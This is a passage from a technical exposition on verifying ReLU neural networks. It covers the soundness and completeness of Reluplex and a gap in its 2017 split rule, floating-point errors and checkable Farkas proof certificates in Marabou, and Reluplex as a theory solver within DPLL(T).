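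The proof is by cases on the rule applied to an unfinished leaf that σ satisfies. If the rule is ReluSuccess, the tree gets a SAT leaf. If it is a pivot or an update, the child has the same bounds and an equivalent tableau, so σ satisfies the child too.

Bound tightening also leaves σ in place, because the derived bounds hold for every assignment that satisfies the leaf's equations and bounds.

A split sends σ to one of the two children, according to the sign of xᵇ:

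- If σ has xᵇ ≤ 0, the ReLU constraint gives xᶠ = 0, and σ satisfies the inactive case.
- If σ has xᵇ ≥ 0, the ReLU constraint gives xᶠ = xᵇ. The added equation then holds with its new variable at 0, and σ satisfies the active case.

The two remaining rules return UNSAT, and the proof shows that neither applies to a leaf that σ satisfies. Failure₂ applies only if a variable's lower bound is above its upper bound, and no value of σ could lie between such bounds. Failure₁ applies only if a basic variable is out of bounds and its row has no slack. As in simplex, no assignment could then satisfy both that row and the bounds, which contradicts the fact that σ satisfies them.

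The satisfiable query on the small network, with the input between 0 and 1 and the output between 0.5 and 1, shows how a solution survives splitting. One solution has the input 0.7, with the values (0.7, 0.7) for neuron 2 and (−0.7, 0) for neuron 3. If the solver splits neuron 2, this solution satisfies the active case, and if it then splits neuron 3 there, the solution satisfies the inactive case. That leaf contains a solution, so it can never become UNSAT. The solver may well answer SAT there with a different solution, the one with the input 0.5.

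### Why repairs are safe

A repair doesn't change the bounds or the solutions of the equations, so it cannot remove σ from a leaf. It also cannot produce a false SAT answer, because ReluSuccess checks all the bounds and ReLU pairs at the end, regardless of how the solver found the values.

UNSAT answers depend on the current values only through the Failure₁ rule, which uses them to check whether any variable still offers slack. A repair can therefore affect when the rule applies. But the argument that Failure₁ is correct requires only that the current values satisfy the tableau, and every update ensures this by recomputing the basic variables.

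A repair could produce a wrong answer if it did not recompute the basic variables. Suppose the tableau contains the row x = y, with x basic, both variables must lie between 0 and 1, and y is currently 1. If a faulty repair set x to −1 and left y alone, x would be below its lower bound, and y could not be increased to raise it because y is already at its upper bound. The Failure₁ rule would then apply, and Reluplex would return UNSAT, although x = y = 0 is a solution. Reluplex avoids this by directly changing only non-basic variables and then recomputing the basic ones to match.

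The direction of a repair, the splitting threshold and the order of the splits affect how long the search takes, but for the same reason they cannot make an answer wrong.

Two techniques from the earlier sections, under-approximation and conflict analysis, are not among the rules in the table, but the lemmas show whether their answers are correct. Lemma 3 still holds with under-approximation, so SAT answers are correct. However, the narrower range may exclude σ, in which case Lemma 2 fails, so an UNSAT answer does not prove that the original query is unsatisfiable. Conflict analysis keeps both SAT and UNSAT answers correct, because the smaller derivation tree, which leaves out irrelevant splits, refutes the same part of the query.

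### Every query has an answer

The completeness proof in the journal version uses a derivation that always reaches an answer. This derivation applies ReluSplit once to every pair in R, which gives 2ⁿ leaves for n ReLUs, and then runs simplex on each leaf with Bland's rule or another strategy that prevents cycling.

The linear constraints of such a leaf enforce every ReLU, so if simplex brings all variables within their bounds, every ReLU pair is consistent and ReluSuccess can replace the ordinary Success rule. Otherwise simplex ends with UNSAT. The result is a witness if any leaf is SAT and a refutation if all are UNSAT.

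The bounds on some pairs fix their phase before the solver splits them. For example, if xᵇ must lie between 1 and 3, the inactive case lowers its upper bound to 0 but leaves its lower bound at 1. Failure₂, a rule that the 2017 paper did not have, closes this leaf immediately. Without it, the solver can get stuck if xᵇ is non-basic, because the Update rule cannot give xᵇ a permitted value and Failure₁ applies only to basic variables.

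The completeness proof does not use repairs, so the rules would still be complete without Update_b, Update_f and PivotForRelu. The derivation in the proof is the exhaustive case analysis that Reluplex is designed to avoid. For the strategy that repairs first and splits later, the guarantee comes from the termination argument, which relies on the same fact about fully split leaves.

### The gap in the 2017 rules

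In the 2017 paper, ReluSplit sets xᵇ ≥ 0 in one subproblem and xᵇ ≤ 0 in the other, and changes nothing else. Katz and colleagues nevertheless give almost the same completeness proof, in which they split until the rule no longer applies and then run simplex on every leaf. They argue that the bounds at each leaf force every ReLU to be active or inactive, so any solution of the leaf's linear constraints also satisfies the ReLUs.

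The bounds determine which case applies to each ReLU, but no constraint in the leaf forces xᶠ to take the value that case requires.

The query that asks the small network for an output between 1.5 and 2, with the input between −1 and 1, is a counterexample to the proof. It has no solution, but the following assignment satisfies its linear part:

```
x₁ = 0      (x₂ᵇ, x₂ᶠ) = (0, 1.5)      (x₃ᵇ, x₃ᶠ) = (0, 0)      x₄ = 1.5
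```

In this assignment, neuron 2 outputs 1.5 when it should output 0. Splitting both neurons under the 2017 rule does not exclude the assignment from any of the four leaves, because both xᵇ values are 0, which satisfies both xᵇ ≥ 0 and xᵇ ≤ 0. No leaf can therefore end in UNSAT. None can end in SAT either, because the query has no solution and SAT answers are always correct.

The next table gives the largest output that each leaf's linear constraints allow, ignoring the query's limits on the output. The query requires an output of at least 1.5.

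| Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | 2017 split | 2021 split |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | unlimited | 0 |
| active | inactive | unlimited | 1 |
| inactive | active | unlimited | 1 |
| inactive | inactive | unlimited | 0 |

Splitting in a different order or tightening bounds along the way would not help, as the proof in the 2017 appendix shows. Its version of Lemma 2 requires σ to satisfy the original equations and bounds, but not the ReLU constraints. This lemma is true for the 2017 rules. A split depends only on the sign of xᵇ, so any solution of the linear part remains a solution in one of the two children, whatever its value of xᶠ. The other rules preserve such a solution just as they preserve one that also satisfies the ReLU constraints.

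Therefore, no query with a solvable linear part has a refutation. The query above has a solvable linear part, so it has no refutation. It also has no solution, so it has no witness. The 2017 rules are therefore incomplete, and the lemma that Katz and colleagues prove for soundness contradicts the completeness claim they make a page later.

The soundness proof for the 2017 rules still holds. If a query has a solution, its linear part does too, so the lemma correctly rules out a refutation. The rules as written never give a wrong answer, but they can refute only queries that simplex could refute while ignoring the ReLUs.

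### How the journal version closes the gap

The journal version changes both the split and the lemmas. The active case now adds the equation xᶠ = xᵇ, and the inactive case uses bounds to set xᶠ to 0. Both changes are necessary to exclude the assignment (x₂ᵇ, x₂ᶠ) = (0, 1.5) from both cases. The equation excludes it from the active case because the new variable a₄ = x₂ᶠ − x₂ᵇ must be 0, but here it is 1.5. The bounds on x₂ᶠ exclude it from the inactive case.

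With the new split, the old Lemma 2 would be false, because an assignment can satisfy the linear part, as the old lemma requires, but fit neither subproblem. The journal version therefore requires σ to satisfy the ReLU constraints too. The proof uses this requirement for splits, because a pair with xᶠ = max(0, xᵇ) always satisfies the added constraints in one of the two cases. The lemma now guarantees only that solutions to the full query are preserved, so the solver can refute a query even if its linear part is solvable.

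The added equation also affects Lemma 1. The 2017 version stated that the current tableau and the original one have exactly the same solutions, which is no longer true once a split has added a row. The journal version keeps only the direction needed for SAT answers, that every solution of the current tableau also solves the original. The converse is needed for UNSAT answers, but only for σ, so Lemma 2 now includes that case.

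The journal version makes two smaller corrections about bounds. The 2017 proof of Lemma 3 lists the two tightening rules as the only ones that change bounds and omits ReluSplit. This is harmless because a split only tightens bounds, and the journal version adds the rule to the list. In 2017, Katz and colleagues also wrote that tighter bounds can fix a ReLU in its active or inactive phase, but they didn't give the constraints this requires. The journal version specifies that linear constraints like those of a split should replace the ReLU. This correction matters more, because without those constraints the same gap would appear whenever tightening determined a phase without a split.

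A short argument for the correctness of splitting can easily miss the problem. Albarghouthi, whose version of the split includes the equation, writes F for the whole query and F₁ and F₂ for the constraints of the two cases, and uses the equivalence

```
F ≡ (F ∧ F₁) ∨ (F ∧ F₂)
```

F has a solution exactly when at least one subproblem on the right has one, so the split neither loses nor adds solutions. The same is true of the 2017 split, with xᵇ ≥ 0 as F₁ and xᵇ ≤ 0 as F₂, because every number satisfies at least one of these bounds. Completeness also requires each case to imply the ReLU constraint, so that simplex can decide a fully split leaf without it. Albarghouthi's two cases imply the constraint, unlike the bounds in the 2017 rule.

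### The written rules and the program

The rules as written are incomplete, but one pair of published results suggests that the 2017 program did not have the same flaw. Katz and colleagues tested whether an ACAS Xu network gives the same advice for all inputs in which no value differs from that of a chosen point by more than δ. For one of their points, the solver found a counterexample at δ = 0.05 and returned UNSAT at δ = 0.025 after 609 seconds.

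The 2017 rules, as written, could not have produced that UNSAT answer. If we replace the input of the counterexample for δ = 0.05 with the chosen point itself, recompute xᵇ for the first hidden layer, and leave every other value unchanged, all the equations still hold. The input is now within 0.025 of the point, the output still shows the wrong advice, and only ReLUs in the first hidden layer may be inconsistent. The linear part of the query for this wrong advice at δ = 0.025 therefore has a solution, so the query has no refutation under the 2017 rules. Unless the answer came from an error, the program must have linked xᵇ and xᶠ in some way that the paper left out.

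Most later descriptions of the algorithm include such a link. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, from the same year as the original paper, gives the two subproblems as xᵇ ≤ 0 with xᶠ = 0 and xᵇ ≥ 0 with xᶠ = xᵇ. *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks* (2020), which Katz and Barrett co-wrote, states the rule with the added equation a year before the journal article. These papers describe the procedure but do not document the 2017 code.

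*Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning* (2022) still describes the older form of the split, which sets only a bound on the ReLU's input, although it labels its list of rules as partial and simplified. A solver that implemented this rule literally, with nothing else connecting the ReLU's input and output, would have the same gap as in 2017.

Marabou, the successor to the original program, makes the connection in a different way. As *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) explains, it accompanies each ReLU with an equation that contains an auxiliary variable:

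```
xᶠ = xᵇ + x_aux
```

The auxiliary variable x_aux is the ReLU's output xᶠ minus its input xᵇ. It is 0 when the ReLU is active and is never negative, since max(0, xᵇ) is at least xᵇ. Two of Marabou's bound rules then add what the 2017 split lacked. If the lower bound of xᵇ is 0, the upper bound of x_aux becomes 0, which forces xᶠ = xᵇ. If the upper bound of xᵇ is 0, the upper bound of xᶠ also becomes 0.

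With this equation and these two rules, a split needs to change only the bounds of xᵇ. In the unsolvable query, the assignment with (0, 1.5) for neuron 2 has x_aux = 1.5. The active case excludes it because x_aux must be 0, and the inactive case excludes it because x₂ᶠ must be 0.

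## Rounding errors and checkable proofs

The correctness proofs rely on the current values satisfying the tableau's equations and on every solution of the tableau also solving the original equations. Both require exact arithmetic, but Katz and colleagues' 2017 solver uses double-precision floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers to about 16 significant digits.

Katz and colleagues chose floating point for speed. They estimate that exact computation is usually at least ten times slower. A query on a large network can need millions of pivots, and each one multiplies and divides coefficients throughout the tableau. In exact arithmetic, these coefficients are fractions whose numerators and denominators can keep getting longer. Multiplying two fractions with seven-digit denominators can produce a fourteen-digit denominator, and later pivots may lengthen it further.

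### Checking and rebuilding the tableau

A pivot divides by a coefficient, which can magnify a rounding error. In double precision, 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.3 gives about 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ instead of 0. If a coefficient that should be 0 has this value and the solver pivots on it, the other coefficients in the row grow by a factor of nearly 2 × 10¹⁶. Katz and colleagues therefore try to avoid pivots on extremely small coefficients, which is standard practice in simplex solvers.

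They also measure the accumulated error after every 5,000 pivots. Their solver keeps the original tableau T⁰ and tests the current values against it:

```
error = Σ | α(xᵢ) − Σ T⁰ᵢⱼ · α(xⱼ) |
```

The outer sum runs over the variables that were basic at the start, and the inner sum over those that were non-basic. For the small network with two hidden neurons, this is

```
| a₁ − (−x₁ + x₂ᵇ) | + | a₂ − (x₁ + x₃ᵇ) | + | a₃ − (x₄ − x₂ᶠ − x₃ᶠ) |
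```

Suppose x₁ should be 0.5 but has drifted to 0.500002, while all other values are correct. The first two terms are then 0.000002 each, and the error is 4 × 10⁻⁶. This exceeds the solver's limit of 10⁻⁶, so the solver rebuilds the tableau.

To rebuild the tableau, the solver returns to the original equations and pivots from there to the current set of basic variables. This usually takes far fewer pivots than the solver first made to reach that set, so less error builds up. In the cycling run, for example, the solver could exchange x₂ᶠ and x₃ᶠ a thousand times, but three pivots would still lead from the original tableau to the current one. Most of the ACAS Xu experiments needed at most two rebuilds.

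Katz and colleagues say that these safeguards increase confidence in the results but do not guarantee soundness. One reason is that the error formula checks only the variables' values, which a wrong coefficient does not affect until the solver updates the variable it multiplies. But the Failure rule uses the signs of the coefficients to decide whether a variable has any slack left, so a wrong coefficient could make the solver answer UNSAT while the measured error is still zero. The solver could also reach a wrong answer between two checks.

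### Wrong answers in both directions

Rounding can turn a satisfiable query into an apparently unsatisfiable one without any pivots. Take the query

```
x = p + q      p ≥ 0.1      q ≥ 0.2      x ≤ 0.3
```

Its only solution is p = 0.1, q = 0.2 and x = 0.3. In double precision, bound tightening adds the two lower bounds and gets 0.30000000000000004. This is above the upper bound of x, so a solver with no tolerance for rounding errors returns UNSAT. A solver can avoid this by tolerating tiny violations, but then it may return SAT for a query that has no solution.

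Running the network on the returned input exposes a false SAT answer, but exposing one does not prove that the property holds. No such test exists for a false UNSAT answer.

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) showed that such errors can be found by searching for them. Jia and Rinard examined MIPVerify, a complete verifier, which should either prove a property or find a counterexample. It encodes the network as a mixed-integer problem and solves it in floating point. For two image classifiers, they looked for images that MIPVerify had certified as safe against small changes even though a permitted change altered the classification. They tested 64 images with each of five programs for running the network and succeeded in 82 of 320 cases.

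This shows that someone who controls the input can exploit rounding errors. It is not an estimate of how often verifiers fail on ordinary queries, because Jia and Rinard deliberately chose images for which the property barely held. They also note that others had seen both Reluplex and MIPVerify occasionally return wrong results on large benchmarks.

The success rate depended on the program that ran the network. It was 32 out of 64 for a fast convolution method with large rounding errors, and 8 out of 64 for matrix multiplication on a graphics processor. The deployed network rounds too, and each program rounds differently. Exact arithmetic in the verifier would therefore solve only part of the problem, because the proof would apply to a network computed without rounding, which no standard library runs. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting weights and activations to multiples of fixed step sizes,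 so that rounding the output to the nearest permitted value removes the error.

### A certificate for each leaf

A more practical way to handle the verifier's own errors is to let the solver keep using floating point but have it also return a proof that a simpler program can check. Isac and colleagues developed such a method for simplex-based verifiers in 2022 and knew of no earlier neural network verifier that could produce proofs of UNSAT.

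The proof is a tree. Its internal nodes are the case splits, and each leaf contains a certificate that the linear constraints there have no solution. The certificates come from Farkas' lemma, a classical result about linear constraints. For a set of equations with 0 on the right-hand side and bounds on the variables, exactly one of these statements is true:

- Some assignment satisfies all the equations and bounds.
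- There is a list of multipliers, one for each equation, such that the weighted sum of the left-hand sides is negative for every assignment within the bounds.

The multipliers prove that there is no solution, because any solution would make the weighted sum 0.

The unsolvable query on the small network, with the input between −1 and 1 and the output between 1.5 and 2, needs only simple multipliers. With the auxiliary variables set to 0, its equations are

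```
e₁:  −x₁ + x₂ᵇ = 0
e₂:   x₁ + x₃ᵇ = 0
e₃:   x₄ − x₂ᶠ − x₃ᶠ = 0
e₄:   x₂ᶠ − x₂ᵇ = 0          only if neuron 2 is active
e₅:   x₃ᶠ − x₃ᵇ = 0          only if neuron 3 is active
```

The search tree has four leaves, and each gets its own certificate. Equations that the table does not mention have the multiplier 0.

| Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Multipliers | Weighted sum | Largest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
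| active | active | −1 for all five | −x₄ | −1.5 |
| active | inactive | −1 for e₁, e₃, e₄ | x₁ + x₃ᶠ − x₄ | 1 + 0 − 1.5 = −0.5 |
| inactive | active | −1 for e₂, e₃, e₅ | x₂ᶠ − x₁ − x₄ | 0 + 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 |
| inactive | inactive | −1 for e₃ | x₂ᶠ + x₃ᶠ − x₄ | 0 + 0 − 1.5 = −1.5 |

To check a row, the checker adds up the equations, then substitutes the upper bound for each variable with a positive coefficient and the lower bound for each variable with a negative one. The root of the tree has no such certificate because its linear part has a solution.

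Simplex produces the multipliers as a by-product. In the second leaf of the table, it stopped at the row

```
x₃ᶠ = x₄ − x₁ − a₁ − a₃ − a₄
```

because x₃ᶠ was too large and could not decrease. Each auxiliary variable stands for one original equation, so the coefficients of a₁, a₃ and a₄ are the multipliers of e₁, e₃ and e₄. (If a variable is too small instead, the signs are reversed.) Isac and colleagues' solver records these coefficients for every row.

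### Derived bounds in a proof

A solver can tighten bounds many thousands of times in one run, and most of the resulting bounds may not be used in the final contradiction. Isac and colleagues therefore keep two lists of multipliers for each variable, one justifying its current lower bound and the other its current upper bound, instead of storing a separate proof of each step. When a row gives a tighter bound, the solver combines the lists for the bounds it used and adds the row's multipliers.

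In the earlier query with inputs p and q, for example, the solver needs three rows to derive hᵇ ≤ −2 when g is active. The combined multipliers reduce them to a single equation:

```
−2p + 2q − hᵇ = 0
```

If h is also active, hᵇ is at least 0. Since p is at least 2 and q is at most 1, the left-hand side is at most −4 + 2 − 0 = −2, a contradiction.

Combining equations cannot prove some bounds that come from the ReLU itself, such as x₂ᶠ ≤ 1 when x₂ᵇ ≤ 1. The solver stores each such step as a lemma, with the multipliers that justify the old bound and the name of the ReLU rule that gives the new one. The checker accepts only rules from a fixed list.

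ReLU bounds settled the unsolvable query on the small network without a split. In a proof, these bounds become four lemmas: x₂ᶠ ≤ 1, x₃ᶠ ≤ 1, x₂ᵇ ≥ 0.5 and x₃ᵇ ≥ 0.5. Multiplying e₁ and e₂ by −1 and adding the results then gives −x₂ᵇ − x₃ᵇ, which is at most −1.

### Repairs leave no trace

Neither proof of this query contains a repair. The same four certificates prove the result however many repairs the solver tries before it splits. They refer only to the original equations, the splits and the bounds, so the checker doesn't need the values the solver tried.

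Repairs can still affect the size of the proof tree, because they influence which ReLU the solver splits first and which rows it uses to tighten bounds. But an error in a repair cannot make an invalid certificate pass, because the checker recomputes the weighted sum from the original query.

### How well the proofs hold up

The checker walks through the tree and confirms that each split covers both cases of a ReLU in the query, that each lemma follows an allowed rule, and that each leaf's multipliers give a contradiction. It needs no division, the operation that makes pivots sensitive to rounding.

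Isac and colleagues added proof production to Marabou and ran it on 180 ACAS Xu queries, of which 113 were UNSAT. The proofs had more than 1.46 million leaves, and the checker rejected 77 of them. It accepted every leaf for 97 of the 113 queries. They then ran cvc5, an SMT solver, on the 77 rejected leaves. It found each one UNSAT in less than 20 seconds, so Marabou's answers on those leaves were right even though its certificates were wrong.

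Producing the proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average, and checking them took 66.5% less time than solving the queries. The overhead may be higher in normal use, because Isac and colleagues had to switch off several bound-tightening methods that could not yet produce proofs. Marabou simplifies each query before proof production starts, so checking the proof would not reveal a mistake made at that stage.

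A proof can also be very large, since its tree may have exponentially many leaves. No one knows whether every UNSAT query has a short proof of any kind, a question equivalent to whether NP equals coNP.

### Smaller proofs

Proof size is also a practical problem. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* reports an average of about 302,000 lists of multipliers per proof on ACAS Xu. Its proposed method removes unnecessary lemmas in two stages. It first traces each contradiction back to the lemmas behind it and discards any lemmas that no contradiction uses. It then looks for contradictions that are stronger than they need to be.

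In one example, the weighted sum is −f₁ + b₃ − 2f₂ − 4f₃ + 2y, and its largest possible value is −2. The proof uses a lemma that lowers the upper bound of b₃ from 1 to 0. Without the lemma, the largest value rises to −1, which is still negative, so the solver can drop the lemma.

The next table gives average results for the version that also accounts for how many other lemmas each removal would make unnecessary. The averages cover only queries that every tested version solved.

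| Benchmark | Lists of multipliers | Checking time | Solving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 → 53,145 | 66.4 → 8.2 s | 266 → 288 s |
| Control systems (cersyve) | 163,592 → 51,493 | 13.8 → 2.8 s | 87 → 105 s |
| Image classification (CORA) | 49,202 → 11,550 | 1,633 → 365 s | 1,278 → 1,406 s |
| Wine classification (MaxLeaky) | 55,343 → 34,847 | 2.7 → 1.9 s | 60.9 → 60.0 s |
| Robot navigation | 25,550 → 8,027 | 0.32 → 0.11 s | 0.55 → 0.59 s |
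| Text classification (SafeNLP) | 55,067 → 10,063 | 5.9 → 1.0 s | 14.7 → 15.9 s |

Minimization shrinks the proofs by 37% to 82%. On the image benchmark, the original proofs took longer to check than to find, while the minimized proofs take less time to check than to find. Smaller proofs also save memory during the search. With a limit of 16 GB, the original version ran out of memory on 57 of 180 ACAS Xu queries and proved 82 UNSAT. With the first stage alone, the solver never ran out of memory and proved 107 UNSAT, although it exceeded the time limit on 29 others.

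### Who checks the checker

A checker is much simpler than a verifier, so proving it correct is more realistic. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) argues that the checker must therefore meet a higher standard of reliability, ideally with a proof that it is sound. Marabou's built-in checker does not meet this standard because it is an ordinary C++ program that itself uses floating-point arithmetic.

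Exact arithmetic is more practical in a checker than in a solver. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that the time to check a certificate in exact fractions grows only linearly with the number of non-zero coefficients and the length of the fractions. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes a system on this basis, in which an untrusted solver exports its multipliers as fractions. If all the variables have finite bounds, small errors in the multipliers don't invalidate the proof as long as the weighted sum stays negative.

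Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, rewrote Marabou's checker in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover and exact arithmetic. They proved that if the checker accepts the multipliers at a leaf, the linear constraints there have no solution. They also proved that the two cases of a ReLU split cover every solution and that all eight of Marabou's ReLU bound rules are valid. They left the final step for later work: combining these results into a proof that the whole program accepts only correct proof trees.

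The more reliable Imandra checker was also far slower. On 90 UNSAT queries about robot navigation, both checkers accepted every proof, but the Imandra version took about 106 seconds on average and the C++ version about 0.05. Desmartin and colleagues attribute much of this 2,000-fold difference to data structures chosen to make the Imandra checker easier to verify, so a faster version may be possible.

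*Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) still describes importing checked solver proofs into general theorem provers as a future step. In *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine*, Davis, Sha and colleagues (2026) instead directly verified part of a verifier called VERAPAK. They used the verification language Dafny to prove that VERAPAK's central algorithm, which divides the problem into parts, always terminates and is structurally correct. The proof does not cover the interchangeable routines that decide each part, so a rounding error in one of them could still produce a wrong answer.

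## Reluplex as a theory solver in DPLL(T)

Katz and colleagues present Reluplex as a theory solver, which is one component of an SMT solver. Most SMT solvers use a SAT solver for the logical structure (the "and", "or" and "not") and a theory solver for the statements about numbers or other objects. In the runs so far, Reluplex also managed its own case splits, but in this design the SAT solver can manage them instead.

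### How DPLL(T) divides the work

DPLL(T) is the usual way to connect the two solvers. DPLL is a search procedure for purely logical formulas, named after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland, who developed it in the early 1960s. The T stands for the theory.

An atom is a statement that is either true or false, such as x₄ ≥ 1.5, and a literal is an atom or its negation. A clause joins literals with "or". The input is a list of clauses that must all be true at once, and the procedure works on it as follows:

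1. The SAT solver treats every atom as a true-or-false variable, without regard to its meaning, and chooses a value for one of them.
2. If all literals of a clause but one are false, the SAT solver makes the last one true. This step is unit propagation.
3. The theory solver checks whether the literals chosen so far can all hold together.
4. If they cannot, it returns a set of literals that contradict each other. At least one of them must be false, and the SAT solver adds this fact as a new clause.
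5. The SAT solver takes back choices until the new clause can be true, and continues. If a clause is false and there is no choice left to take back, the answer is UNSAT. If every clause is true and the theory solver finds no contradiction, the answer is SAT.

Take the small network with two hidden neurons and an input between −1 and 1, and ask whether its output can leave the range from −0.5 to 1.5. The equations and the input range are clauses with a single literal. Only one clause offers a choice:

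```
x₄ ≤ −0.5   or   x₄ ≥ 1.5
```

Suppose the SAT solver tries x₄ ≤ −0.5 first. The output x₄ is x₂ᶠ + x₃ᶠ, and neither term can be negative, so the theory solver reports a contradiction. The other constraints in that contradiction are fixed parts of the query, so the new clause is "not x₄ ≤ −0.5". Unit propagation then makes x₄ ≥ 1.5 true, which leaves nearly the same unsolvable query as before. One run covers both ways the property could fail, while Reluplex on its own needs a separate query for each.

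Nieuwenhuis, Oliveras and Tinelli give the standard formal account of DPLL(T) in *Solving SAT and SAT Modulo Theories*. They state it as a set of rules for moving from one solver state to another, as Katz and colleagues do for Reluplex. This makes it possible to prove correctness and termination without specifying every choice the solver makes.

### What a theory solver must offer

The SAT solver adds and removes constraints constantly, so a theory solver has to do more than decide one fixed problem. Dutertre and de Moura (2006), in *A Fast Linear-Arithmetic Solver for DPLL(T)*, list four operations:

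| Operation | Task | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Assert | add an atom to the current set | a reported contradiction is real, but Assert may miss one |
| Check | decide whether the current set is consistent | the answer is always right |
| Backtrack | return to the last saved consistent state | the constraints are equivalent to the saved ones, but the values may differ |
| Propagate | find further atoms that follow from the current set | every atom found does follow, but there may be others |

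Assert can use a quick, incomplete test because Check does a complete one. The SAT solver can add several atoms in a row and then call the slower Check once.

Assert and Check must also explain every contradiction by naming atoms that cannot all hold, and Propagate must name the atoms behind each of its conclusions. The complete set of current atoms would correctly explain any contradiction, but the resulting clause would exclude only that one combination. A shorter explanation excludes every combination that contains it. Dutertre and de Moura compared two of their solvers with an earlier one that lacked minimal explanations, and saw dramatic improvements from using explanations in which every atom is necessary.

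### Simplex with a fixed tableau

Earlier simplex-based theory solvers built the tableau during the search. Each new inequality added a row, and backtracking removed it again, sometimes after an extra pivot. Dutertre and de Moura avoid this by separating the equations from the bounds before the search begins. One of their examples is

```
x ≥ 0
x + y ≤ 2   or   x + 2y − z ≥ 6
x + y = 2   or   x + 2y − z > 4
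```

They introduce s₁ = x + y and s₂ = x + 2y − z, and the clauses become

```
x ≥ 0
s₁ ≤ 2   or   s₂ ≥ 6
s₁ = 2   or   s₂ > 4
```

The two equations form the tableau and hold regardless of what the SAT solver chooses. Every atom is now a bound on a single variable, so adding an atom changes a bound and never adds a row.

Backtracking takes little computation. The solver saves each bound on a stack before changing it, and restores it when backtracking. It also keeps the variable values from its last successful check. Those values satisfied the tighter bounds, so they also satisfy the restored, looser ones, and the solver needs no pivots to return to an earlier state.

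The same design gives short explanations. Suppose the tableau starts as s = −x + y and t = x + y, and the SAT solver adds x ≤ −4, x ≥ −8 and s ≤ 1. After one pivot, simplex has

```
y =  x + s        x = −4    y = −3
t = 2x + s        s =  1    t = −7
```

The SAT solver now adds t ≥ −3. To raise t, simplex would have to raise x or s, but both are at their upper bounds, so the Failure rule applies. The explanation consists of the bounds that block the row and the bound that t violates:

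```
x ≤ −4      s ≤ 1      t ≥ −3
```

The bound x ≥ −8 does not contribute to the conflict, so the explanation omits it. The new clause requires at least one of the three atoms to be false. In general, if a variable is too small, the explanation contains its lower bound, the upper bound of every variable with a positive coefficient in its row, and the lower bound of every variable with a negative coefficient. If the variable is too large, upper and lower bounds swap. Dutertre and de Moura show that these explanations are always minimal.

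Propagation also takes little computation. Once x ≥ 5 holds, for example, x ≥ 3 must be true and x ≤ 2 must be false. The solver can also use the rows of the tableau to tighten bounds and check whether a new bound makes any atom true or false. In tests on real-arithmetic problems, a fast, incomplete form of propagation worked better than either no propagation or a complete form that needed pivots.

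One complication is that negating x ≤ 3 gives the strict inequality x > 3. Dutertre and de Moura write it as x ≥ 3 + δ, where δ stands for an arbitrarily small positive number. Bounds and values then have the form c + kδ, and the solver compares them by c first and by k only if the c's are equal. The tableau's coefficients stay ordinary fractions.

With a limit of one hour and 1 GB of memory per problem, their solver decided 1,281 of 1,343 benchmark problems. The next best program, Yices, decided 1,114.

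### What Reluplex inherits

Reluplex inherits the separation of tableau and bounds, the pivots and updates, and the Failure rule, whose failing row can serve as an explanation. It tightens bounds with the same row calculation that Dutertre and de Moura use for propagation, but uses the results to fix the phases of ReLUs. It does not use the exact arithmetic that SMT solvers normally use.

Case splits fit the fixed tableau less well. Under the corrected rule of 2021, the active case adds the equation xᶠ = xᵇ, so a solver that follows the rule literally has to remove a row when it backtracks, which Dutertre and de Moura wanted to avoid. Marabou keeps the equation xᶠ = xᵇ + x_aux in the tableau from the start, so it can undo a split by restoring the bounds, without removing a row.

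A larger difference is that repairing violated ReLU constraints does not always lead to an answer, and Check must always reach one. Simplex with Bland's rule does so for any set of linear constraints, but Reluplex needs case splits to be a complete theory solver.

### ReLU as an atom

A theory fixes which symbols a formula may contain and what they mean. For linear real arithmetic, these are the rational constants, addition, subtraction, multiplication by a constant, and comparisons. Katz and colleagues add one more symbol, ReLU(x, y), which is true exactly when y = max(0, x). The unsolvable query is then a plain list of atoms that must all be true:

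```
x₂ᵇ = x₁       x₃ᵇ = −x₁       x₄ = x₂ᶠ + x₃ᶠ
ReLU(x₂ᵇ, x₂ᶠ)                 ReLU(x₃ᵇ, x₃ᶠ)
−1 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1                    1.5 ≤ x₄ ≤ 2
```

An ordinary SMT solver does not know this symbol. For such a solver, the user has to write each ReLU as a disjunction:

```
(xᵇ ≥ 0 and xᶠ = xᵇ)   or   (xᵇ ≤ 0 and xᶠ = 0)
```

Both encodings have the same solutions, but they divide the work differently between the SAT solver and the theory solver. With disjunctions, the SAT solver must choose a case for every ReLU before it can return SAT, even for ReLUs that simplex would have left consistent anyway. The theory solver receives only the linear constraints of the chosen cases, so it has no ReLU pairs to repair. With n ReLUs, this encoding can lead to up to 2ⁿ linear problems.

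When each ReLU constraint is an atom, every clause has a single literal, so the SAT solver has no decisions to make. The theory solver receives the whole network at once and can try to repair violated ReLU constraints. The disadvantage is that the SAT solver no longer has variables for the ReLU phases, so it cannot learn clauses about them.

### Splitting on demand

Many other theories require their solvers to distinguish cases. Suppose a program writes the value v at position i of an array, and the entry at position j does not change. Then either i and j are different positions, or the entry was already v. A theory solver for arrays could explore both cases itself, but it would have to duplicate the SAT solver's machinery for choosing cases, backtracking and analysing conflicts.

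Barrett, Nieuwenhuis and colleagues (2006), in *Splitting on demand in SAT modulo theories*, propose that the theory solver should stop at such a point and return a clause that lists the cases. The SAT solver then chooses one, like any other literal. If a rule turns a set of constraints D into the cases D₁ to Dₙ, the general form is

```
not D   or   D₁   or   …   or   Dₙ
```

For a ReLU this becomes

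```
not ReLU(xᵇ, xᶠ)   or   (xᵇ ≥ 0 and xᶠ = xᵇ)   or   (xᵇ ≤ 0 and xᶠ = 0)
```

This statement is a lemma of the theory, meaning that it is true for all values of xᵇ and xᶠ, so adding it cannot remove a solution. A SAT solver needs it in the form of clauses. The ReLU atom is always true in a network query, so its negation can be left out, and four clauses remain:

```
xᵇ ≥ 0    or   xᵇ ≤ 0
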